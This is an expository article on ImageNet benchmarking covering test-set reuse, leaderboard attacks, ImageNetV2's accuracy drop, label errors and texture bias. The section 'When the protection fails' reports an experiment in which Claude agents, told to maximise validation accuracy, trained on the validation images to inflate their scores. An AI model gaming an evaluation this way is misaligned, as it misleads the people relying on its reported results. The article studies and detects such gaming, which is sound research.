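Blum and Hardt propose giving participants less feedback. Their method, the Ladder, privately calculates each new model's score and compares it with the record, the best score reported so far. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of the margin and reports the result, which becomes the new record. Otherwise it reports the old record again. If the record is 80% and the margin is half a point, the Ladder reports 80% for a model that scores 80.3% and 81% for one that scores 80.9%.

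This defeats the random-guess attack because the attacker learns something only when a list sets a new record, and each new record is harder to beat. Among 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight would set a record even if no margin were required, so the attacker has that many useful lists to combine instead of 500.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), no matter how the participant uses the answers. Each improvement to the record must be at least as big as the margin, so the record can improve only a limited number of times. A short list of which submissions improved it, and to what score, therefore describes everything the participant has learned, and the bound has to cover far fewer possible histories. The table compares the three rates for 50,000 images, leaving out constants in the last two columns.

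| Models scored | Chosen in advance | Worst case with exact scores | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 points | 4.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 14 points | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 45 points | 7.4 points |
| 50,000 | 1.2 points | 100 points | 7.6 points |

For a small number of models, the Ladder's guarantee is no better than the worst case without the Ladder, but the guarantee hardly weakens as people keep submitting.

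A second version of the Ladder sets the required margin automatically, at about one standard error of the gap between the two models. If MoE-ViE and its closest rival differ on 2,500 images, the margin is 50 images, so the Ladder would not have reported MoE-ViE's 25-image lead.

Blum and Hardt tested this version on the 1,785 valid submissions to a past photo-quality competition and got almost the same ranking as the official one. The Ladder is weaker against a participant with many accounts, since each account gets its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 30 accounts, as in the Baidu case, would need about 30 times as much.

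No ImageNet leaderboard is known to use the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt think careful researchers do something similar anyway. A researcher who only checks whether a new model is well above the previous best, and ignores small ups and downs, learns about as much from the test set as the Ladder would reveal. Recent ImageNet papers only partly fit this description, because many treat leads of half a percentage point or less as progress.

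### What happened on other benchmarks

Competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, offer a way to check whether reusing test data inflates scores. Kaggle splits its test data into a public part, on which competitors see their scores during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts for more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, who ran such contests at Kaggle, write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that they were "deeply surprised" by this, since thousands of teams may compete on the same data.

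Kaggle competitors know that private data will decide the ranking, so they have a good reason to distrust a small gain on the public data. Researchers who publish ImageNet results have no such incentive. The closest equivalent to Kaggle's private data is the new test set that Recht and colleagues collected, on which models scored lower but kept nearly the same order.

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much choosing hyperparameters on the test set inflates accuracy. They used five small benchmarks, none of them ImageNet, and eight networks on each. In each run, they split the data afresh and trained a network with 30 randomly chosen hyperparameter settings. They then picked the setting with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy, and took the difference between their test accuracies as the inflation. They did 30 runs per network on each benchmark, training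 36,000 models in total.

| Benchmark | Task | Average inflation, by network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs in ten classes | 0.08 to 0.18 points |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.20 to 0.85 points |
| MNIST-1D | simplified handwritten digits | 0.72 to 1.56 points |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.99 to 1.58 points |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 1.26 to 2.81 points |

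The inflation was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images in total, while each of the other datasets has fewer than 10,000 examples. Chance affects scores less on a larger test set, so the inflation on ImageNet, with its 50,000 validation images, is probably closest to that on CIFAR-10. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 networks on 2,000 new images, where the networks chosen using test data did no better than those chosen using validation data.

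When all eight networks had their settings chosen on the test data, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal networks swapped places. But when only one network had this advantage, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing models is reasonable if everyone tunes on the test set, and unfair if only some do. Nearly everyone does so on ImageNet, but to different degrees. A company that can afford 300 training runs will raise its score more this way than a university group that can afford ten.

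The experiment probably understates what a determined team could gain, because its settings were random. A researcher who uses each score to decide what to try next gets more information from the test set than a search that ignores earlier results.

### An experiment on ImageNet itself

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this more realistic kind of search by having AI agents do the research. Each agent, a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus, wrote training code, trained a network, saw its score and decided what to change, for up to several hundred rounds. For ImageNet-1k, one of the eight tasks, the team randomly split the 50,000 validation images into 25,000 that the agent could get scores on and 25,000 held-out images that it got no information about. The agent had to train every network from scratch in under ten minutes on eight graphics processors,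 so its accuracy was about 66%, which is low for 2026.

On all eight tasks, scores on the two sets rose together, and the agents' many attempts produced no visible overfitting. In another round, the agents were told only whether a model had beaten the record, which is a stricter form of the Ladder. They did at least as well on the held-out data as they had with exact scores. On the five classification tasks, including ImageNet, the gaps between the two sets in this round were between 0 and 1.9 points.

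This is good evidence that one diligent researcher inflates scores very little in a few hundred attempts. It can't show how much the whole field has inflated them since 2012, because both halves come from the same 50,000 public images. Claude knows which network designs work well on ImageNet from papers in which researchers chose those designs by their accuracy on all 50,000. If that process favoured designs that happen to suit these photographs, it raised the scores on both halves equally, and comparing the halves can't detect it.

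### Why the effect is small

Mania and colleagues think the main protection against inflated scores is that the models resemble each other. They compared 66 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to the best of about 2018, and measured the share of images that each pair either both got right or both got wrong. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the networks had made their mistakes independently. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

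If two models nearly always succeed and fail on the same images, a lucky set of photographs raises both scores by about the same amount, so scoring the second adds little extra chance of a fluke. Mania and colleagues first ignored this similarity and calculated that 257,397 models about as accurate as the 66 could be scored on 50,000 images with 95% confidence that every score is within one point of the truth. (The general formula above allows only about 550 because it must hold even for a model with 50% accuracy, where chance affects scores most.) Accounting for 85% agreement raised the number about fourfold. Also assuming that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent raised it to 100 million.

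These figures are for models chosen in advance. Mania and colleagues also have a proof for models that depend on earlier scores, but it assumes that every model the researcher might have tried resembles one of a fairly small number of others. That is plausible, but nobody can list all the models that researchers might have tried. Similar models can also still make progress, since two that agree on 85% of images can differ by up to 15 points in accuracy.

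ImageNet's 1,000 classes also help limit inflation. A wrong guess reveals the right answer when there are two classes, but rules out only one of 1,000. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of scores an attacker needs for a given amount of inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined the largest inflation possible for any number of classes.

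Feldman and colleagues then attacked the ImageNet validation set with 5,200 submissions, starting from a ResNet-50 with 75.1% accuracy. They used a version of the majority-vote attack that gives more weight to guesses with higher scores. The attack raised accuracy by 0.42 points when it used the network's confidence in each class. The gain was 1.44 points when the attack changed only the 10,000 least confident of the network's 50,000 answers, and 3.0 points when it also chose only between the network's top two guesses for each of those images.

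The gain is modest for so much effort, and Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do this by accident. But the experiment also shows that the protection from having many classes depends on how many of them are still plausible for an image. A good network often narrows the choice to two, such as "laptop" and "notebook", which makes the attack almost as easy as it is with only two classes. As networks improve, the large number of classes therefore protects the validation set less.

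Arora and Zhang's explanation is that successful methods can be described briefly. They imagine a referee who knows everything about the subject up to the day the test set was made, then falls asleep like Rip van Winkle. They ask how long a message the referee would need on waking to build a particular network. The message has to explain anything invented during the sleep, since researchers may have adopted it because it suited the test images. It can leave out the network's millions of internal numbers, because the referee can train a new copy that works about as well.

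Arora and Zhang needed 426 bits to describe ResNet-152, one of the best networks of 2015, to a referee who already knew AlexNet. There are at most 2^426 descriptions of that length, and all of them could in principle be listed before anyone collects the test images, so they count as models chosen in advance, however the researchers actually found the network. With k = 2^426, the formula for such models gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Arora and Zhang use a sharper version for networks with low error rates. ResNet-152's top-5 error on the validation set is 4.49%, and they conclude with 95% confidence that its true error is at most 7.39%.

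The bound therefore allows up to 2.9 points of inflation. It also depends on judgements about what the referee knew. If AlexNet's methods also have to be explained, the description grows to 729 bits and the bound to 8.49%. Still, of the three explanations, this is the only one that gives a firm limit for a real ImageNet network without assuming anything about the other models researchers tried.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on their agents. After an agent found a good network, another copy of Claude summarised the method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh copy then had to rebuild the network using only that summary and the training data. Across the eight tasks, 38 of 41 rebuilt networks came within 5% of the original's performance; on ImageNet, five of seven did.

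Unlike Arora and Zhang's referee, however, the fresh copy has information from after 2012. It can expand a few words into a complete recipe partly because that information includes what later worked on ImageNet. The experiment shows that the agents learned little from the validation images beyond what would fit in a short note, but it doesn't show how much the field had already learned from them.

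Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations are true at once, which fits the evidence. None of these explanations can rule out an inflation of half a percentage point on ImageNet, which is as large as many leads reported in recent papers.

### When the protection fails

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They gave them the validation images and labels instead of just scores, and told them their sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy. They also made some of the validation sets much smaller, keeping only 500 images from 100 classes for ImageNet. Across the eight tasks, they examined 102 networks, each the best its agent had found so far. For 38 of them, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

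The agents overfitted by training on the validation data. On ImageNet, they mixed extra copies of the validation images into the training set. The improvements disappeared when a fresh agent, with no access to the validation data, rebuilt the networks from summaries of up to 128 tokens. This test identified all 38 overfitted networks and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

A set of 500 images is much easier to exploit than one of 50,000. But the ImageNet validation images and labels are as accessible to every researcher as they were to these agents, and only convention keeps people from training on them. Researchers can also train on them by accident. For ImageNet, Bertran and colleagues did not let their agents use pretrained networks, because the outside data those networks were trained on might include validation images.

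Most of the protections above depend on people tracking a single score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied benchmarks that score models on several criteria, such as different tasks, and let users decide how to weight them. A model can then be the best in many ways, so many more submissions set a record, and developers learn something about the test data from each record. Allouah and Duchi prove that the amount of test data needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of the logarithm of the number of submissions, a method like the Ladder needs as much data as one that reports every score.

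They demonstrated the problem with attacks on four benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker took two existing models and submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which one should answer each question. As in Blum and Hardt's attack, it combined the promising rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker learned a score only when a submission set a new overall record. In the other, it learned a submission's results on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one.

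Averaged over the four benchmarks, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials when feedback was limited to new overall records, and in 95.2% with the richer feedback. It never came first on the held-out questions. So limiting feedback to new records did not stop the attack either, though it made false winners about half as common.

ImageNet's headline score is a single number, but the public labels let anyone calculate a model's accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes and see which classes it confuses. Allouah and Duchi caution that models' stable ranking on new ImageNet photographs does not show that a benchmark stays reliable when developers use many such detailed comparisons. Their results come from deliberate attacks, and they leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary research.

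## Why do models score lower on a new test set built the same way?

In 2019 Recht and colleagues published ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the procedure used for the original validation set. Every model they tested scored lower on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The main reason is probably that the new photographs are slightly harder to recognise, although the team tried to match the difficulty of the old ones. Missing and wrong labels also contribute. Test-set reuse, which had worried the team, seems to explain little of the drop.

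### Repeating the recipe

The team copied the validation set rather than the training set, partly because nearly all the validation photographs came from Flickr. Like the original organisers, they searched Flickr for the WordNet synonyms of each class, but they looked for photographs from the year after July 2012, when the organisers released the final data. ImageNet might already have used up the good photographs from earlier years, and photographs from those years might also include near-copies of images that models had trained on. The team sorted the results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" ranking, which might depend on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models recognise.

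When a class had too few usable photographs, the team widened the search with extra query words, translations and a second year of uploads. They collected 208,145 candidate photographs in all.

Mechanical Turk workers then judged the candidates in grids like the original ones. The team hid at least six validation images in every grid, so the same workers judged both old and new photographs. From these judgements the team calculated selection frequencies (the share of workers who accept an image as an example of its class) for both sets, to use in place of the organisers' unpublished voting thresholds.

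Finally, the researchers reviewed every image they had picked and replaced any that were mislabelled or unlike the originals, repeating this for 33 rounds until nothing needed changing. In one round, about half the great white shark images showed museum models or statues, so they replaced some with images of live sharks. Such decisions are subjective, but they did not cause the drop, because a ResNet-50 scored about 4 points higher after the review than before it.

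### Three test sets from one pool

Recht and colleagues drew three test sets of 10,000 images from these candidates, each with ten images per class. For the main version, "matched frequency", they sorted each class's validation images into five bands by selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the validation images of goldfish had a selection frequency between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that band. For "threshold 0.7", they drew images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and for "top images", they took the ten with the highest selection frequency in each class.

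| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched frequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Top images | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 with the same workers. All three versions have reviewed labels and come from the same Flickr searches, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. That gap is roughly as large as the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it. The team concluded that they could have built an even harder set from correctly labelled photographs that more than half the workers had accepted.

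"ImageNetV2" without further detail normally means the matched-frequency version, since it is the only one meant to reproduce the validation set.

### A lower score in nearly the same order

Recht and colleagues tested more than 60 models on the new images, including some that use Fisher vectors, a technique from before AlexNet. Here are five of them:

| Model | Validation set | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Rank, old and new |
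|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1st, 3rd |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21st, 21st |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43rd, 44th |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64th, 64th |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65th, 65th |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which the team equates with losing about five years of progress. But few models changed places by much, and a straight line describes the relation between old and new top-1 scores well:

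new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model at 60% on the validation set scores 46.4% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 13.6 points. A model at 80% scores 68.6%, a drop of 11.4 points, so the better model's lead grows from 20 points to 22.2. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19.

### Three gaps

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the validation images, and D the population they came from, meaning all the photographs that the original procedure might have produced. Let S′ and D′ be the new images and their population. For any model,

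acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the inflation in scores from choosing models by their results on S. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the two procedures. The third is the sampling gap, which depends only on the particular 10,000 photographs drawn for the new set. For example, if a model scored 80% on S, 79% on D, 69% on D′ and 68.5% on S′, its drop of 11.5 points would consist of 1 point from the adaptivity gap, 10 from the distribution gap and 0.5 from the sampling gap.

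Researchers can measure only the first and last of those four scores, so they can't calculate the size of each gap. The sampling gap should be small, though, because a score on 10,000 images is within about one point of its expected value 95% of the time. Nearly all of the drop must therefore come from the other two gaps, and a single model's scores aren't enough to separate them.

### What the slope shows about overfitting

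Recht and colleagues separated the two gaps by comparing many models. Later models usually have higher scores and more years of test-set reuse behind them. If much of their lead came from fitting the particular images in S, it would shrink on new images. For example, if 3 points of a 10-point lead were adaptive overfitting, only 7 would remain on ImageNetV2, and the slope of the line would be 0.7. The leads grew instead, so the team concluded that the distribution gap causes most of the drop. On CIFAR-10, which they rebuilt the same way, the slope was 1.69.

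A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained five copies of ResNet-50, each time holding out a different 50,000 training images and training on the validation images instead. Top-5 accuracy on the held-out images was between 92.55% and 92.62%, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If researchers had chosen ResNet-50's design because it happened to suit the validation images, it should have scored lower on the held-out images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the training images may have influenced design choices too.

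Recht and colleagues point out a gap in the slope argument. If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the line would move down but keep the same slope. Ruling that out would take new images from D itself, which nobody has.

There is another difficulty, which is that 1 is not quite the right slope to compare with. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each photograph has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

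Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising μ makes all the photographs harder and lowers the number inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. This shift lowers accuracy by more percentage points for a classifier near 50% than for one near 100%, because Φ is steepest at 50%.

In the published scores, AlexNet falls from 56.5% (0.164 inside Φ) to 44.0% (−0.151), a shift of 0.315. The same shift would take PNASNet from 82.9% (0.950) to 73.7% (0.635). Harder photographs alone would widen PNASNet's lead over AlexNet from 26.4 points to 29.7, a slope of 1.12. The fitted slope is 1.11, about what one would expect from a harder test with no overfitting.

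But the slope can't reveal a small amount of overfitting. If overfitting inflated PNASNet's score by one point more than AlexNet's, the slope would fall by only about 0.04, which is well within the uncertainty. PNASNet scored 72.2%, 1.5 points below the calculated figure. The cause could be overfitting, chance, or a wider spread of difficulty in the new set. Recht and colleagues offer the difficulty model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

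### Seven votes out of ten

Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that the matching process had made the matched-frequency images harder to recognise than the validation images, though it was meant to make them equally easy. Recht and colleagues matched measured selection frequencies, usually based on about ten workers per image, which are noisy estimates of the true frequencies. The errors do not cancel out because the old and new images came from pools of different quality.

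Suppose seven of ten annotators accept a photograph. Perhaps 90% of all annotators would accept it, or perhaps only 50% would. Exactly seven of ten would accept it 5.7% of the time in the first case and 11.7% of the time in the second.

If half the photographs in the pool are of each kind, the chance that a photograph with seven votes is of the 90% kind is 5.7/(5.7 + 11.7), or 33%. Its expected true frequency is then 0.33 × 0.9 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.63. If nine-tenths of the pool are of the 90% kind, that chance rises to 82% and the expected true frequency to about 0.83.

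The validation images resemble the second pool because they had already passed one round of voting when the organisers built ImageNet. The new candidates resemble the first because they came straight from a Flickr search. When Recht and colleagues paired a new photograph with an old one that also had a reading of 70%, the new one was probably harder to recognise.

Collecting more votes per photograph would fix this, but collecting more photographs would not. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues assume particular bell-shaped distributions of true frequency for the two pools. When n annotators judge each image, the matched set then behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + 4) comes from the better pool, the validation set. With ten annotators, 71% of the matched set looks like the validation set and 29% like unfiltered Flickr results. With 40 annotators, the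 share that looks like the validation set rises to 91%.

The original votes can't reveal the mistake because the two datasets were matched on them. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes, 40 per image, for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the validation set. ImageNetV2 was slightly ahead of the validation set in the original votes, at 73% to 71%, but behind in the new ones, at 80.7% to 85.2%.

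They had also changed how they recruited workers, so they looked for the same effect in Recht and colleagues' data. When they redid the matching with only five of each image's votes, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise were causing it.

### From 11.7 points to 3.6

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies were distributed like those of the validation set. To do this, they gave more weight to the new images that people recognise easily and less to the others. The average drop over their models was 11.7 points before this adjustment.

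They got a drop of 5.7 points when they treated the 40-vote readings as exact. That correction is still too small, because 40 votes are also noisy. They next got 4.6 points with the jackknife, a standard method that recomputes an estimate with one annotator left out at a time to see how it changes with the number of votes. Their preferred method fits smooth curves to the true frequencies and to a model's accuracy at each frequency, and allows for noise in the votes. It leaves a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, so the faulty matching accounts for about 8.1 points of the original drop.

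The correction assumes that annotators vote independently and all have the same chance of accepting a given image. In reality, some people accept almost anything and others very little. Engstrom and colleagues think allowing for this would probably explain more of the drop. The preferred method also assumes that the curves have roughly the right shape. The result hardly changed when the team varied the number of adjustable parameters, which is reassuring but does not test every possible shape.

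Some of the remaining 3.6 points could also come from a change in the workers who judged the images. Workers approved the validation images around 2010, and a later group voted on them again in 2018. Only the later group judged the new images, and their idea of a "throne" or a "nail" may have been a little different. The rest of the gap could come from other differences between the photographs or from adaptive overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues can't separate these explanations, for the same reason that Recht and colleagues couldn't.

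The correction also weakens the slope argument. Engstrom and colleagues' fitted slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. At the low end, 0.92, PNASNet would lose about two points more than AlexNet, which would be consistent with some extra overfitting in later models. But the correction also leaves a much smaller drop for overfitting to explain.

The 8.1 points are a flaw in ImageNetV2 only if the aim is to copy the validation set. They are also evidence that the models lose accuracy quickly on photographs that people find slightly harder, and both teams agree on that.

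### How much is due to the labels?

Top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2 still assumes one correct label per image. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) relabelled the matched-frequency set to check how often that is true. The EVA-02 model proposed 20 classes for each image, and two annotators picked all that applied. If they disagreed or left out the original label, as they did for 6,425 of the 10,000 images, one of five annotators with more experience revised the answer. The final labels gave 47.9% of the images two or more classes, 50.8% one, and 1.3% none.

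In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used these labels to score 315 models. Top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the validation set. The drop in multi-label accuracy was only 0 to 11 points, and it was under one point for 78 models. They conclude that the drop in top-1 accuracy comes largely from scoring against a single label.

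That conclusion is too strong, because the labels for the two sets came from different procedures. The comparison used ReaL labels for the validation set, which probably miss many valid labels. Only 16% of the images labelled in ReaL have more than one label, compared with 48% for ImageNetV2. A model is more likely to be marked correct on an image with more accepted labels, so the comparison favours ImageNetV2. Volkov and colleagues, who found several labels on a third of the validation images, expect problems of this kind to be about as common in ImageNetV2.

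Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had avoided this problem by having the same people label both sets. Three of them marked 182,597 predictions right or wrong. The predictions came from 72 models and covered about 40,000 images, half from the validation set and half from ImageNetV2. In samples of 1,000 images from each set, 30.0% of the validation images and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid labels, a much smaller gap than the one between 16% and 48%.

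With these labels, every model still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2, so better labels remove roughly half of the 11 to 14 point drop. The team labelled images from all three versions of ImageNetV2, and Anzaku and colleagues note that it is unclear which version some of the results are for. The images behind these results were probably mostly from the matched-frequency version, because an even mixture of the three would have lowered top-1 accuracy by only about 4 points.

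Some of the drop comes from labels that are wrong, not just incomplete. All 66 of Guo's supervised models failed on 726 of the ImageNetV2 images (7.3%), compared with 3.8% of the validation images. People judged the labels wrong for 67% of those ImageNetV2 images and 61% of those validation images, or about 4.8% of ImageNetV2 and 2.2% of the validation set. That difference would lower each model's ImageNetV2 score by about 2.6 points relative to its validation score. The estimate may be too high, because the ImageNetV2 annotators chose from EVA-02's 20 proposals and had no obvious way to confirm an original label that was not among them.

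The effect of better labels must overlap with the 8.1 points from the faulty matching, since together they would exceed the whole drop. Fewer workers will click on a photograph if its label is wrong or names a small object in the corner, so a low selection frequency often reflects a bad label. None of these studies applies both corrections at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop would remain.

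### People on the same two sets

Shankar and colleagues also had five of the paper's authors classify 1,000 images from each set, choosing among all 1,000 classes. All five had trained for the task, and three had worked on the labels, though not in the six months before the training began. Their multi-label accuracy on ImageNetV2 was within one percentage point of their accuracy on the validation set. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can handle the difference between the two sets, and that models' sensitivity to it is a real weakness.

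Different working conditions may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that people recognise the ImageNetV2 images less readily. The five took a median of 26 seconds per image and could consult a written guide and 100 example photographs for each class, while the Mechanical Turk workers clicked through grids of 48 images. A photograph that is easy to miss at a glance can be as easy as any other to recognise on a careful look. A small drop could also go undetected, because with 1,000 images each score is uncertain by one to two points either way.

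### What happens to a ranking

The top models in Recht and colleagues' experiment were too close together for their order to mean much. NASNet rose from fourth on the validation set, at 82.5%, to first on ImageNetV2, while PNASNet fell from first to third, yet both scored 72.2% on ImageNetV2. If one of two networks is right and the other wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 new images, the standard error of the lead is about 32 images, or 0.3 points. ImageNetV2 is therefore too small to confirm half-point leads like those in many recent papers. The stable order is evidence about larger leads, such as the roughly 20 points between AlexNet and ResNet-152.

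This evidence also comes only from models that had learned from ImageNet's own labels. Shankar and colleagues compared models with five people. The best network, a large one first trained on a billion Instagram photographs, scored 95.5% on the validation set and beat two of the people, who scored 91.9% and 94.7%. On ImageNetV2 the network scored 89.6%, behind all five people, including those two, who scored 91.1% and 93.9%.

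## Do models recognise the object, or other features that go with it?

Models do both, and correct answers count the same towards ImageNet accuracy either way. A network trained on ImageNet's labels can classify an image correctly from an animal's fur, the water under a boat or another object that often appears nearby. Such networks rely on these features more than people do and make poor use of an object's overall shape. Some models trained on much larger datasets do better, though how much better depends on how researchers measure it.

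### Why the score looks the same either way

Suppose that 40 of the 50 validation photographs of freight cars show graffiti, and that graffiti rarely appears in other classes. A model that answers "freight car" whenever it detects graffiti would score 80% on the class, the same as a model that recognises the freight cars themselves but misses ten unusual ones. Telling the two models apart requires photographs of freight cars without graffiti and of walls with it. The validation set would have few of these, because the organisers found its images with the same kind of searches as the training images, so the features that appear with freight cars are mostly the same in both sets.

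The object fills only about a third of the picture in the average class, which leaves plenty of room for other features. Small pieces of the object can also be enough to classify a picture, as Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). Their network looks at patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, works out how strongly each patch suggests each class, and adds up the results without regard to where the patches were. Its top-5 accuracy was 87.6%, higher than the 83.6% with which AlexNet won the 2012 challenge.

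### A cat with elephant skin

An object's shape and texture normally indicate the same object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos, Bethge and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a cat's silhouette with the cracked grey skin of an elephant, a bear made of aluminium cans and an airplane filled with clock faces.

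The set has 1,280 images. As *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* explains, they combine 16 shapes with the textures of the same 16 categories, with five images for each pairing. (The 80 images that pair a category with itself contain no conflict.) The categories are broad, so any breed of cat counts as "cat". If a network calls the cat with elephant skin a cat, it has answered by shape, and if it answers "elephant", by texture. Any other answer counts as neither. The shape bias is then

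shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks answered by texture more often than by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on copies of the ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. This preserves the shapes, but the textures no longer reveal the class. The network's shape bias rose to 81%, while its accuracy on the ordinary validation images was about 60%, against 76% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. Part of the loss must come from training on painted images and testing on photographs, but a network that can't use texture also loses information that helps on this test.

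### What the shape bias leaves out

An image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so the test measures whether a network relies more on shape or texture when the two conflict. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture indicate the same object, and a network might use both.

The formula also ignores every answer that matches neither clue. A network that answers by shape on 600 images and by texture on 600 has a shape bias of 50%, as does one that answers by shape on 60 and by texture on 60. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) therefore proposes an absolute measure. It uses pairs of images made of the same pieces, arranged to show a different object in each. A model that uses only the pieces can't get both right. Of 86 models, the highest-scoring included DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, which learned from very large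 collections of images without labels or with captions. Models that did well also tended to rely more on the object and less on its background.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, May 2026) illustrates the problem with the relative measure. When only an object's outline gave its shape, five strong networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. This gives a seemingly good shape bias of 56%, but people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials.

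The researchers tested people and networks differently. They told people whether to name the shape or the texture, but for the networks they recorded the probability given to each. They reply that the networks would still do worse than people, at 61%, even if both kinds of answer counted as correct. That is a good reply about recognising outlines, but it doesn't show that the networks ignore shape in ordinary photographs.

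*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested what networks use when cues do not conflict by suppressing one kind of information at a time and measuring how far accuracy fell. It concluded, against Geirhos and colleagues, that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline such as the tip of an ear. But while models for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images relied most on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. One would expect this variation if networks learn whatever predicts the labels in their training data.

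The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain both fur and the edge of an ear, so Brendel and Bethge's network could have used either. It couldn't use the arrangement of the patches, and the strongest evidence against ImageNet-trained networks is about whether they use that arrangement.

In a 2026 *iScience* study, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared how people and more than 200 neural networks of many designs recognise altered images of objects, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reported. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur, without an outline, and some consisted of many small copies of the object, which keeps the detail but destroys the overall outline. Every network did worse than people when the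 silhouette was the only clue, and none fully reproduced the pattern of human results across all the conditions.

A black silhouette is unlike nearly all the images in ImageNet, so some of these failures may come from unfamiliarity. A network could make good use of outlines in photographs and still fail when shown only an outline.

### Moving the object somewhere else

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues studied the role of image backgrounds. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and fish, then cut the objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background came from another photograph of the same broad class, and in another it came from a photograph from a randomly chosen class.

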